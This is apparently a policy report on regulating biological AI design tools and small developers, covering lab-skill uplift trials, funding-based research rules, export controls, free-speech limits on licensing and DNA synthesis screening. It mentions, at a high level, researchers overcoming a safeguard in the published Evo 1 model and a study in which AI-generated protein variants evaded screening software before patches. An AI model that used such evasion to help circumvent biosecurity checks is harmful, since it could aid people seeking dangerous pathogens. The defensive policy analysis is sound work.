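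The laboratory trial supports Jia and colleagues on the easy skills. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model. But hardly anyone completed the core sequence after about 150 hours of practice, even with the equipment and materials provided. Jia and colleagues also cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American students earned in 2022. This is weaker evidence, because a degree comes with years of teaching, but it does show that many people are no longer beginners.

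Better laboratory skills would not lead to a proportional rise in attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Presumably most people able to cause an outbreak would still not want to. These forecasts are guesses about a rare event, though, and a doubling would be a large change.

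### What the evidence shows about each kind of actor

Independent researchers are the hardest group to generalise about because they range from curious teenagers to retired virologists. A teenager can run many published tools and get good answers to technical questions but, on the 2025 evidence, would probably fail at the laboratory work. A retired virologist needs no help with laboratory work and may gain a lot from a design tool. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of trained biologists using AI in a laboratory, so there is least evidence about the people with the most to gain.

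Someone who alters an open model usually can't check the result without a laboratory. The main danger is that someone with a laboratory will download the altered model.

Academic groups build most of the design tools, and many can also make and test the resulting designs. Even a professor with four students may therefore be able to carry out every step, from design to testing. That ability doesn't imply any intent to cause harm, and colleagues in a university laboratory might notice something odd.

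Young companies probably have similar abilities and more money, and they can pay other firms to do laboratory work. There is little evidence about them because they publish less. The best example is still Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which produced a list of toxic molecules.

Large developers have far more computing power than anyone else, but design tools rarely need it. These developers' influence comes mainly from the general-purpose models and agents they supply to everyone else. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered five cases of scientists using its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Five cases from one company's monitoring are not a representative sample, but they fit the rest of the evidence, in which AI is most useful to people who already know what to ask.

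## Why are individuals and small groups harder to regulate?

Individuals and small groups are harder to regulate mainly because governments wrote the rules for recipients of federal grants, research institutions and developers of very large AI models, and many small developers are none of these. New legislation could reduce the difficulty, but it could not recall model weights already published, and it would do little about people who work undetected or in another country. A few laws already apply to everyone in the United States, but only when biological materials, harmful intent or exports are involved, so they rarely cover a person who posts a design tool online.

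### No grant and no committee

The main penalty in the July 2026 policy is the loss of federal funding, which is no threat to someone who never had any. The U.S. Government acknowledges that a nationwide ban needs new legislation, and it leaves privately funded work to a group of agencies that will explore the options. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the May 2025 executive order had already called for a strategy on research without federal funding, so progress has been slow.

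A sole proprietorship counts as a "research institution" under the policy, but has no binding duties unless it receives federal life-science funds. The U.S. Government warns unfunded institutions that doing the kinds of research it restricts, without equivalent oversight, may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. That might worry a start-up that hopes for a defence contract, but it would hardly worry a retired biologist.

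Funding is a poor proxy for size, though. A consultant with one small federal life-science grant has to comply, while a large drug company without one does not. A professor at a federally funded university can't avoid the rules by finding a private donor, because the university must look for privately funded gain-of-function work and report it to its main funding agency every year. Congress could cover privately funded companies too by passing a law that applies regardless of who funds the research, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend.

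A one-person business cannot form its own five-member review committee, and the July policy does not mention the outside committees that the 2014 policy allowed. If agencies accept outside committees, an independent researcher could pay for a review. Colleagues who see what a scientist does every day would be harder to replace. The lack of a committee matters less for work done only on a computer, because a committee would have almost no grounds to object to it.

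### Finding the people who build the tools

Few companies train the largest general-purpose models, so regulators can easily identify them. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) notes that the White House began its 2023 voluntary commitments on AI with only seven companies. Design tools have far more developers, so checking compliance takes more time and money, and even agreeing on good practice is slow.

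If a reviewer spent two days on each of the 1,196 recent biological models in Epoch AI's count, the work would take about 2,400 working days, which eleven people could complete in a year. Most of the developers identify themselves because scientists want credit for their work. A regulator could find them by searching for papers, as Epoch AI did, but many of the models would already be public by then.

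People who don't publish are much harder to find. Training a large language model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which a government can notice. By contrast, Moulange and colleagues report that training RoseTTAFold, the protein-structure model, took eight graphics chips four weeks and cost about $10,000. To a cloud company, such a customer looks like thousands of others. Someone who fine-tunes a published model on a home computer is even harder to detect. But secrecy matters as well as size, since a drug company that keeps its models private is almost as hard for an outsider to see.

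### Costs, fines and lawsuits

Some compliance costs are much the same for everyone, so they burden small groups most. A $50,000 safety assessment, for example, would cost five times as much as training RoseTTAFold did. Moulange and colleagues note that small laboratories also lack the money and expertise for strong cybersecurity. This is a good reason not to impose large companies' duties on small developers, but a weaker reason to ask nothing of them, since a short questionnaire might take a professor an afternoon.

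Once a fine exceeds everything a person owns, making it larger adds no deterrent. A $1 million fine, the maximum under California's SB 53, would ruin a graduate student, but the state would never collect most of it. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Companies have the same limit at a higher amount. A start-up with $5 million could not compensate the victims of a billion-dollar accident, and probably no company could pay for a pandemic.

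Lawsuits work best against a defendant with money or insurance. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also doubt that existing liability law is enough for design tools, partly because it applies only after harm has occurred. They discuss making developers pay for harm if the developers failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping safety tests. A stricter version would make developers pay however careful they had been. Its supporters compare an AI model to a wild animal, whose owner is liable for injuries even if the cage was well built.

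Moulange and colleagues note that nearly all open-source licences also disclaim liability for misuse. A disclaimer presumably binds the user who accepts the licence but not anyone that user injures. Even so, a victim would have to connect the injury to the tool.

Unlike fines, prison frightens even people who have no savings. Losing a career can also be a serious threat. A professor barred from federal funding for five years could lose a laboratory, while a rich company might treat a fine as a business expense. So governments can deter individuals, but only when the conduct is a crime or the person's job depends on following the rules.

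### Nobody can recall a published model

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably get them back. The same problem arose with gun designs in 2013, when Defense Distributed, a small Texas group, put the blueprints for a 3D-printed pistol online. The State Department soon ordered the group to remove them, but by then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, according to Huang.

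A company that keeps its weights private, by contrast, can withdraw access to a model after releasing it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then removed access for everybody, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made security commitments, and access began to return the next day, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports.

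The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as exporting a model, and someone sued within two weeks. Still, a single letter to one company made a technology unavailable worldwide for almost three weeks. The letter would have had very little effect if the weights had been public.

As Chan and colleagues observe, the decision to release a model therefore determines which safeguards anyone can enforce later. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, and that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that researchers have already overcome a safeguard in one biology model, Evo 1 (the predecessor of Evo 2), after its developers published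 the weights.

This is an argument for checking models before release. When it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, its developer can wait for more evidence and still publish later, but cannot take an open model back once it is published. A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes, so it can rely more on learning from experience than the developer of an open model can.

The argument has limits. Delay can also do permanent harm, since patients can die waiting for a medicine that arrives a year late. And withholding weights achieves little if another group can rebuild the model from a paper and public data for a few thousand dollars. So the argument is strongest for a model that could plausibly help someone cause severe harm and that others would struggle to reproduce, perhaps because it depends on unpublished laboratory data.

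The argument also does not depend on the developer's size, since weights released by a famous company would spread at least as fast as a student's. Small groups are affected more because academic scientists have good reason to publish openly, which lets other scientists check their work and build on it. A large company has more reason to keep control of its tools, and often has the staff to do so. Google DeepMind, for example, restricts its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

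### Working from another country

Moulange and colleagues warn that such scattered development invites regulatory arbitrage, in which developers exploit whichever country has the weakest rules. Many governments would have to coordinate their laws to prevent it.

A large company could move too, but it would still want to sell to American and European customers, and those governments can make compliance a condition of doing business. A student who gives a model away from a country without AI laws has no sales for them to block and no bank account within their reach to seize. Someone in Ohio can download a tool published in any country, so a strict American rule on release might barely change which tools that person can get.

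### Laws that bind every person

No single federal law covers biosafety and biosecurity as a whole. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only enforceable biosafety and biosecurity penalties are in the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls certain dangerous organisms and toxins. Other criminal laws and export controls also apply to everyone, with or without a grant.

The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets the criminal penalties behind the Select Agent Program. Anyone, including an amateur working in a garage, can go to prison for up to five years for knowingly possessing a listed agent without the required registration or knowingly transferring one to an unregistered person. The maximum is ten years for certain "restricted persons", who include fugitives and people convicted of a serious crime.

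But the programme does not cover computer files or organisms not on its list. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that someone could develop a new pathogen without breaking these rules. They favour controls based on what an organism can do, which would cover new pathogens but would still apply only to physical material.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), section 175 of the federal criminal code, covers any biological agent or toxin, not just those on a list. Anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses one for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. The statute also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, so police can act before a weapon is finished. It is one of the few laws that a person can't avoid by moving abroad, because it applies there if an American commits the offence or is the victim.

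Another offence in the same section does not require proof that the person wanted a weapon. The U.S. Code sets a maximum of ten years in prison for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by genuine research or another peaceful purpose. An independent researcher with a large culture of a dangerous microbe would need a good explanation, even if the microbe were not on any list.

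Neither offence fits a person who publishes a design tool for honest reasons. As under the chemical weapons law, publishing a tool that a stranger later misuses presumably does not count as knowing assistance. Congress also stated, when it passed the biological weapons statute in 1990, that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research.

Export controls have a broad exemption for public material. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2026), the Commerce Department's export rules do not apply to most unclassified software posted on a public website. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024) also exempts the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. An engineer may therefore need a licence to email a controlled program to one colleague abroad, but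 not to post it publicly online.

The Commerce Department's exemption for material posted online does not cover some encryption software or files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The department could presumably try to exclude certain design tools too, but so far it has moved away from controlling AI models. In November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally rescinded a never-enforced Biden-era rule that would have controlled some model weights. The State Department controls military items separately, without the same exemption for posting online. Moulange and colleagues found it unclear how the two sets of rules apply to design tools.

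### Can the government license publication?

If Congress required every developer to obtain a licence before publishing a design tool, opponents would call the requirement a prior restraint. In a prior restraint, the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

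Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, brought the best-known case about computer code. He had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department classified Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export his paper, source code and written instructions. After he sued, two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

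The Ninth Circuit majority compared cryptographers' source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to a mathematician's equations. The government argued that code was different because it could make a computer do something. The court rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" removed constitutional protection.

The judges applied an older test, under which a licensing rule can stand only if the government must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant has quick access to a court, and the government must go to court and prove its case if it wants to stop publication. The encryption rules failed this test because officials had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and because a court could not review the final decision.

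Bernstein's victory lost its force as precedent in September 1999, when the court's active judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion in their order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government settled before the full court ruled, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). Other courts still adopted much of the reasoning. One appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Another agreed in 2001 that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted the program's function.

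These cases concerned source code. Model weights are different because they are long lists of numbers that even an expert can't read. Rozenshtein therefore argues that distributing weights is not generally protected speech, though he allows for exceptions, such as a release meant as a political protest. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, opposes export controls on AI models and says that code is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. That seems the safest course, since deadlines and court review would make licensing fairer even if the Constitution did not require them.

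Rozenshtein's distinction would help the government less with design tools than with chatbots. An academic group typically wants to publish a paper, source code and weights together. If the government could restrict only the weights, someone with the paper and code would still need a great deal of money to recreate a leading chatbot, but could recreate many design tools for a few thousand dollars if the data were public. To keep such a tool out of circulation, officials would have to restrict the paper or the code, where the constitutional objection is strongest.

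Congress has gone much further with nuclear weapons by making certain information about them classified from the moment it exists. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that no such rule covers the output of biological AI tools.

### The same model from five developers

Suppose five American developers each release the same model, which designs enzymes to break down grease in restaurant drains. It has 500 million parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens of public protein data. By the standard estimate, the training took about 1.5 × 10^20 operations, which would cost about $200 on one rented H100 chip. Each developer posts the weights, the code and a short paper publicly online, and none of them plans to make an enzyme.

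The independent researcher is a programmer working at home. The academic group belongs to a university that receives federal life-science funding, while the young company is funded only by private investors. The fourth developer fine-tunes an existing open model on the same data until it performs identically. The large developer also sells a leading chatbot.

In the table, "not triggered" means that the law binds the developer but does not apply to this release.

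| Rule | Independent researcher | Academic group | Young company | Person who fine-tunes | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 research policy | No duty | University must evaluate the project | No duty | No duty, unless working at a funded institution | Must evaluate only if it has federal life-science funds |
| California's law, and New York's from January 2027 | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | Covers its chatbot, not this model |
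| EU rules for general-purpose models | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | Cover its chatbot, not this model |
| Select Agent Program | Not triggered | Not triggered | Not triggered | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Biological weapons statute | Not triggered | Not triggered | Not triggered | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Commerce Department export controls | Exempt once public | Exempt once public | Exempt once public | Exempt once public | Exempt once public |

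Of the five, only the academic group certainly needs its project evaluated, and even that evaluation would not stop the release.

If any of the five in the table had built the model to help with an attack, the biological weapons statute could apply to them, whatever their size or funding. If the large developer had instead released a new leading chatbot, it would owe all the duties of a frontier developer, while the other four could not afford to train one.

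Suppose the young company became cautious and shared its model only with approved researchers, some of them abroad. The export exemption for published software would no longer apply, because it requires release without restrictions on further distribution. The company would need a licence only if the software, the recipient or the intended use were controlled, which is unlikely for a grease enzyme. But it would still have to check, so restricting access would create more legal work than posting the model for everyone.

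### Are small developers the main problem?

Large developers raise some larger concerns than small ones do, partly because a general-purpose model reaches far more people than most design tools. If one user in a million had harmful intentions, a chatbot with 100 million users would have about a hundred such people, while a specialised model with 300 downloads would probably have none. A failure in the chatbot's safeguards could help all hundred at once.

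Large companies are easy to find but can also influence the rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the Trump administration's voluntary review of new AI models apparently excludes open-weight models. The article attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and an association of small technology companies. Small companies can evidently lobby too, at least when they organise and share an interest with a much larger one. A professor or hobbyist acting alone has little chance of influencing the rules.

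Most individuals also lack the materials and skills to turn a biological design into a physical product. In 2023, Moulange and colleagues knew of no public record of anyone using a design tool to make a biological weapon. They expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes, or from people in existing research facilities. Three years of better AI may have increased the number of people capable of misuse, but beginners' difficulties in the 2025 laboratory trial suggest that the number was still fairly small then.

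The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes a "streetlight effect", in which each oversight programme focuses only on the problems that its existing tools can address. Grant rules direct attention to professors, and compute thresholds to chatbot makers. Privately funded companies with good laboratories may be the more worrying gap, because they have equipment that hobbyists lack but don't face the compulsory review that professors do.

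## Can checks on DNA orders and laboratory services reach everyone?

Checks on DNA orders could reach almost everyone who wants to turn a biological design into physical material, whether they work for a university or a start-up or have no employer. American policy covers far fewer people, because it only controls where recipients of federal life-science funding buy their DNA. Two bills would cover every supplier in the American market, but Congress seems unlikely to pass either before they lapse in January. Checks on laboratories that run experiments for customers, and on companies that make chemicals to order, are less developed.

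Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the supplier makes the material. Regulators may never find everyone who builds or alters a design tool, but most people who want to make what it proposes still have to buy DNA from a much smaller number of companies. Suppliers can screen an order without knowing which AI model, if any, produced the sequence.

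Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and RNA "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint". They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and company disclosures to leave an attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

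The industry started screening on its own. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists made a working virus from synthetic DNA. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The need was already clear before that guidance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how a buyer in 2006 obtained a fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA from a commercial supplier that did not vet the order adequately.

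Many large suppliers now screen orders, but experts estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI. Nearly all of those orders are presumably harmless, but suppliers that skip the checks save money and can undercut those that do them.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. It was 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security charity NTI. In June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) had asked in a published letter whether a new framework existed.

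Suppose the orchard group described earlier, which has a federal grant to build two hundred phages, orders its DNA in November 2027, when every part of the policy should be in force. The university must buy from an "Adherent Supplier". The health department, working with the agriculture department, will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. Subrecipients, such as a second university that does part of the work and receives part of the grant, must also buy from an Adherent Supplier.

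The policy covers orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. A phage genome usually has tens of thousands, so the policy covers all of the group's orders. The supplier submits each sequence to a "Screener", whose system the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The Screener looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. NIST will maintain the list of these sequences and the algorithm for identifying them.

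The supplier must also verify the customer. If the software flags an order, the Screener reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier separately reports any concern it cannot resolve. Under the 2024 rules only suppliers reported, so whether an order was reported depended more on the judgement of a company that wanted the sale. The supplier must keep its screening records and customer correspondence for at least eight years, in this case until November 2035. An investigator could use them to trace a dangerous sample to an order that had seemed harmless at the time.

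Some laboratories make their own short pieces of DNA with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. Screening suppliers' orders does not cover DNA made this way. NSTM-6 therefore requires funded laboratories to buy new synthesizers from Adherent Suppliers, and the machines must run only jobs that a verified Screener has authorised. NTI considers this a clear advance on the 2024 framework, which covered only the sale of the machine. NSTM-6 allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

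The penalties resemble those in the July research policy. They include up to five years of ineligibility for federal funding, and one researcher's violation can again count against the whole institution. A university therefore has good reason to take purchasing away from individual professors and block suppliers that are not on the list.

The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, with the last taking effect on about 11 October 2027. Before then, NIST has to write the standards, verify the Screeners and start testing suppliers with simulated suspicious orders. The policy makes those duties "subject to the availability of funding", so that date could be delayed.

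### What it replaced

NSTM-6 replaces the 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, and once fully in force it will also supersede the relevant parts of the health department's 2023 guidance. Following the 2024 framework was already a condition of federal life-science funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the 2024 framework's two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides. From 13 October 2026, they were to screen sequences of 50 or more nucleotides and also look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even those from unlisted organisms.

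President Trump ordered the framework's revision nine days after the first date. The new policy has therefore revived an old plan for a 50-nucleotide limit, about a year later than intended. The larger change is in who checks the suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance and, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, could choose any commercial, open-source or in-house screening software. Now NIST will have to verify the system.

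In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a story in *Science*, Wang (2026) presents the policy as making a voluntary practice compulsory. That gives the policy slightly too much credit, because the funding condition already existed on paper. But Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, seems right that moving from trust to verification is real progress.

### Who is still outside

Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money can buy from anyone. Trump's 2025 order was meant to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. NSTM-6 only calls for agencies to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI points out that nothing in the policy enforces this.

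The policy may still affect some of these buyers indirectly, because a supplier that serves both universities and private customers might find it simplest to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told *Science* he hoped companies would do this, since it would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to obtain DNA for an attack. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to join the list, and those customers include the people the research rules also don't cover.

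Esvelt welcomed the policy but thought that some of its key wording was vague and that the 50-nucleotide minimum left a gap a determined attacker might exploit. A lower minimum would produce more false alarms, because very short sequences turn up in many unrelated organisms. Comparing orders between suppliers would probably help more. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a legal safe harbour so that suppliers can share information about orders.

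Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins specialist who had warned about the downsides of restricting research, pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and covers newly sold benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but doesn't require them to do either. She also noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch.

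The old machines are the easiest of these problems to reduce, because they wear out and their owners need supplies and repairs, which gives manufacturers some influence. No purchasing rule can deal with the last problem. Gronvall therefore considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak. This is a good argument against relying on screening alone, but a much weaker one against screening at all, because screening costs little by comparison.

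Endy worried most about NIST, which has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding. Esvelt also expected a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety staff. These concerns seem well founded, and they matter because the policy's advantage over its predecessor depends on someone doing the verification.

### Bills that would cover every supplier

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would regulate sellers instead of relying on conditions attached to buyers' grants. Anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States would have to screen orders and customers, and so would anyone who sells or resells the machines that make it. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would review them at least every two years.

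| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funds, who must buy from listed suppliers | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
| Minimum length screened | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Checks on suppliers | NIST verifies Screeners and tests suppliers | Audits, with surprise tests at random intervals |
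| Comparing orders between suppliers | Not a headline requirement | Required, with protection for customers' privacy |
| Records | At least eight years | No period in the bill |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding for up to five years | Damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company |
| Position on 5 December 2026 | In force in stages until October 2027 | Not law |

The damages are modest for a large manufacturer, but a court could also order a supplier to stop breaking the rules. A supplier that failed its audits could lose its certification too, and recipients of federal funds would then have to buy from another supplier.

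S. 3741 partly addresses Gronvall's point about borders. It covers a factory in any country that sells to an American customer, although collecting damages from a foreign company could be difficult. It does not cover sales from American suppliers to customers abroad, a gap NTI wants Congress to close. It also does not cover purchases made entirely outside the United States. Closing that gap would require other governments to act, and the European Union has a draft law with its own screening rules.

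Representative August Pfluger introduced a House companion, H.R. 10197, on 31 August under the same name as the Senate bill, according to Targeted News Service. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's official title refers to security "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests a similar focus on the market rather than on grants. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and has urged the sponsors to merge them.

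PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed the Senate bill as still in committee in June. In November NTI asked for a law early in the next Congress, which implies it did not expect this Congress to pass one. Legis1, a legislative news service, reported in the autumn that members of the House biotechnology caucus would not push new legislation before the end of the year. If so, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January.

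The House did pass another bill, H.R. 3029, in July. According to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, the bill directs NIST to work with industry on voluntary technical standards. Better standards would help suppliers that want to screen, but the bill would not require other suppliers to do so.

Compulsory screening has prominent supporters, so a lack of support does not obviously explain the delay. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints a letter published on 3 June 2026, in which scientists, technologists and former officials called for compulsory screening and record-keeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Nobel laureates and leaders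 of American DNA manufacturers. FAI, a think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress.

The signatories acknowledge that evidence about AI's present effect on biosecurity is "genuinely mixed", but argue that the case for screening does not depend on that evidence, because biologists recognised the danger decades ago. They also want suppliers to keep records of sequences that seem harmless individually, partly because people may be less likely to place an order if they know investigators can trace it. The letter goes further here than S. 3741, which as introduced does not explicitly require suppliers to keep such records.

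AI companies lose very little by supporting rules for DNA manufacturers, so their signatures are not strong evidence that the rules would be inexpensive. The manufacturers' support is better evidence because they would have to follow the rules, though firms that already screen would also gain if their competitors faced the same costs.

### Can the software recognise an AI design?

A law that covered every supplier would still depend on software that can identify what a sequence does. Most systems compare an order with known pathogens and toxins. The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that this is a weakness because a design tool can produce a protein that works like a known one but has a much less familiar sequence.

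Researchers at Microsoft worked with DNA manufacturers, screening companies and other partners to test whether screening software could recognise altered versions of proteins of concern. They used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins, then ran the sequences through four screening programs, which could not reliably recognise them. The team told the software's developers privately and helped to prepare updates before publishing the results in *Science* in October 2025. After the updates, the programs flagged on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

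That was a large improvement, and it shows what suppliers and AI researchers can do without a law. But the 97% applies to the versions "most likely to work", which the team identified by computer, largely from how closely each predicted structure matched the original, without making any of the proteins. Some versions with poor scores might work, and some with good scores might not. The test also began with known proteins, so it is a poor guide to designs with no known relative.

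The team also did not test whole companies. A supplier might run the updated software but ignore its warnings, or never install the update. NIST's planned tests of both screeners and suppliers would cover this better, provided NIST repeats them as design tools improve. S. 3741 would also have NIST develop models that predict a sequence's function, so that screening depends less on whether the sequence resembles one on a list.

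NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's demonstration that AI-generated proteins can carry a hidden watermark without impairing their function. A supplier that found the watermark would know something about where the design came from. But developers would have to choose to add it, and an unmarked sequence could come from nature, a person or any of the hundreds of tools without watermarks.

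### Laboratories that work for customers

A customer can also pay a cloud laboratory or a contract laboratory to carry out experiments to the customer's instructions. If the laboratory orders the DNA, the supplier checks the laboratory and may find that it has an excellent reputation without learning anything about the customer. No one then checks the customer unless the laboratory does.

NSTM-6 would apply to a laboratory that receives part of a federal grant as a subrecipient, but not to one doing a job for a private client. S. 3741 would cover the sale of DNA to either laboratory. But it does not regulate experiments, and its definition of a supplier might not include a laboratory that makes DNA for a client's project and sends back only the results. Congress could settle this by requiring laboratories to verify their clients, ask what the work is for and keep the answers.

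Such a rule looks practical for cloud laboratories, because there are few of them and their software already has to record every instruction to operate the machines. There are more contract laboratories, they vary more, and many are small firms themselves. But a technician who spends six weeks on a project is much more likely to notice something wrong than a supplier that sees one sequence. Automation removes some of that human attention.

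It makes sense to discuss DNA screening and laboratory regulation together, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues do, because if only suppliers are strict, anyone they turn away has a reason to try a laboratory. A laboratory rule could start with work on living agents or flagged sequences. Checking every client who wants a routine test, such as soil acidity, would waste time.

### Could chemical suppliers do the same?

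Companies that make molecules to order are the closest chemical equivalent to DNA suppliers. They could verify customers and keep records in much the same way. They could also compare each requested structure with the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, some of which cover whole families of chemicals, and use toxicity predictions to flag unlisted molecules for a chemist to review.

Software screening of orders to chemistry contractors would work less well than DNA screening. Many cancer drugs are highly toxic by design, so the software would flag a lot of ordinary pharmaceutical work, and the reviewer would depend heavily on the customer's explanation. A chemist with a laboratory can also avoid contractors, leaving the patchy rules on precursors as the only check.

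The OPCW's advisers worried about vendors that sell synthesis-planning software without checking their users, and the same concern applies at least as strongly to companies that ship the chemicals. Requiring contract manufacturers to verify customers for highly toxic molecules would be a sensible start. It would help most with people who have a design but no chemical skill, because they need a contractor.

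### How an independent researcher proves legitimacy

Requiring every supplier to check orders would cover independent researchers, most of whom are harmless, and could shut many of them out. Suppose a retired botanist working in a rented laboratory orders a pigment gene for a houseplant, priced at about $100. The screening software flags the order because part of the sequence resembles one in a listed organism, which can happen when harmless and dangerous species share ancestors.

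When a professor places an order, the supplier could email the university's biosafety officer and perhaps have an answer the same afternoon. The botanist has no such officer, and an hour of staff time spent checking the order could cost the supplier more than it would earn from the sale, so the easiest course is to cancel it.

Official guidance spares customers some needless questions. A companion guide from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, tells suppliers to verify a customer's legitimacy when an order contains a sequence of concern or the customer is buying certain benchtop machines. Most of the botanist's orders would have needed no special proof. NSTM-6, however, appears to require some verification of every customer. S. 3741 would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks, but it would let suppliers offer faster review only to institutional customers with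 a record of legitimacy, not to people working alone.

An identity document shows who the botanist is but not what the gene is for. Better evidence of its purpose might include a short project description, a delivery address at a working laboratory, past publications and a named scientist who will confirm the botanist's account. None of these is conclusive, and a newcomer may have no publications. Membership of a community laboratory with its own safety officer could be more useful, because somebody there can see the work.

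The Commerce Department could include such a route in its rules, since S. 3741 would require it to decide how suppliers verify legitimacy. An outside body could check the botanist once and issue a credential that every supplier accepted for a year or two, which would spread the cost over many orders. The body would also need to explain refusals and allow appeals. Otherwise one cautious reviewer could end an honest person's research, and the botanist would have no institution to argue the case.

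## Can access to models and data depend on who is asking?

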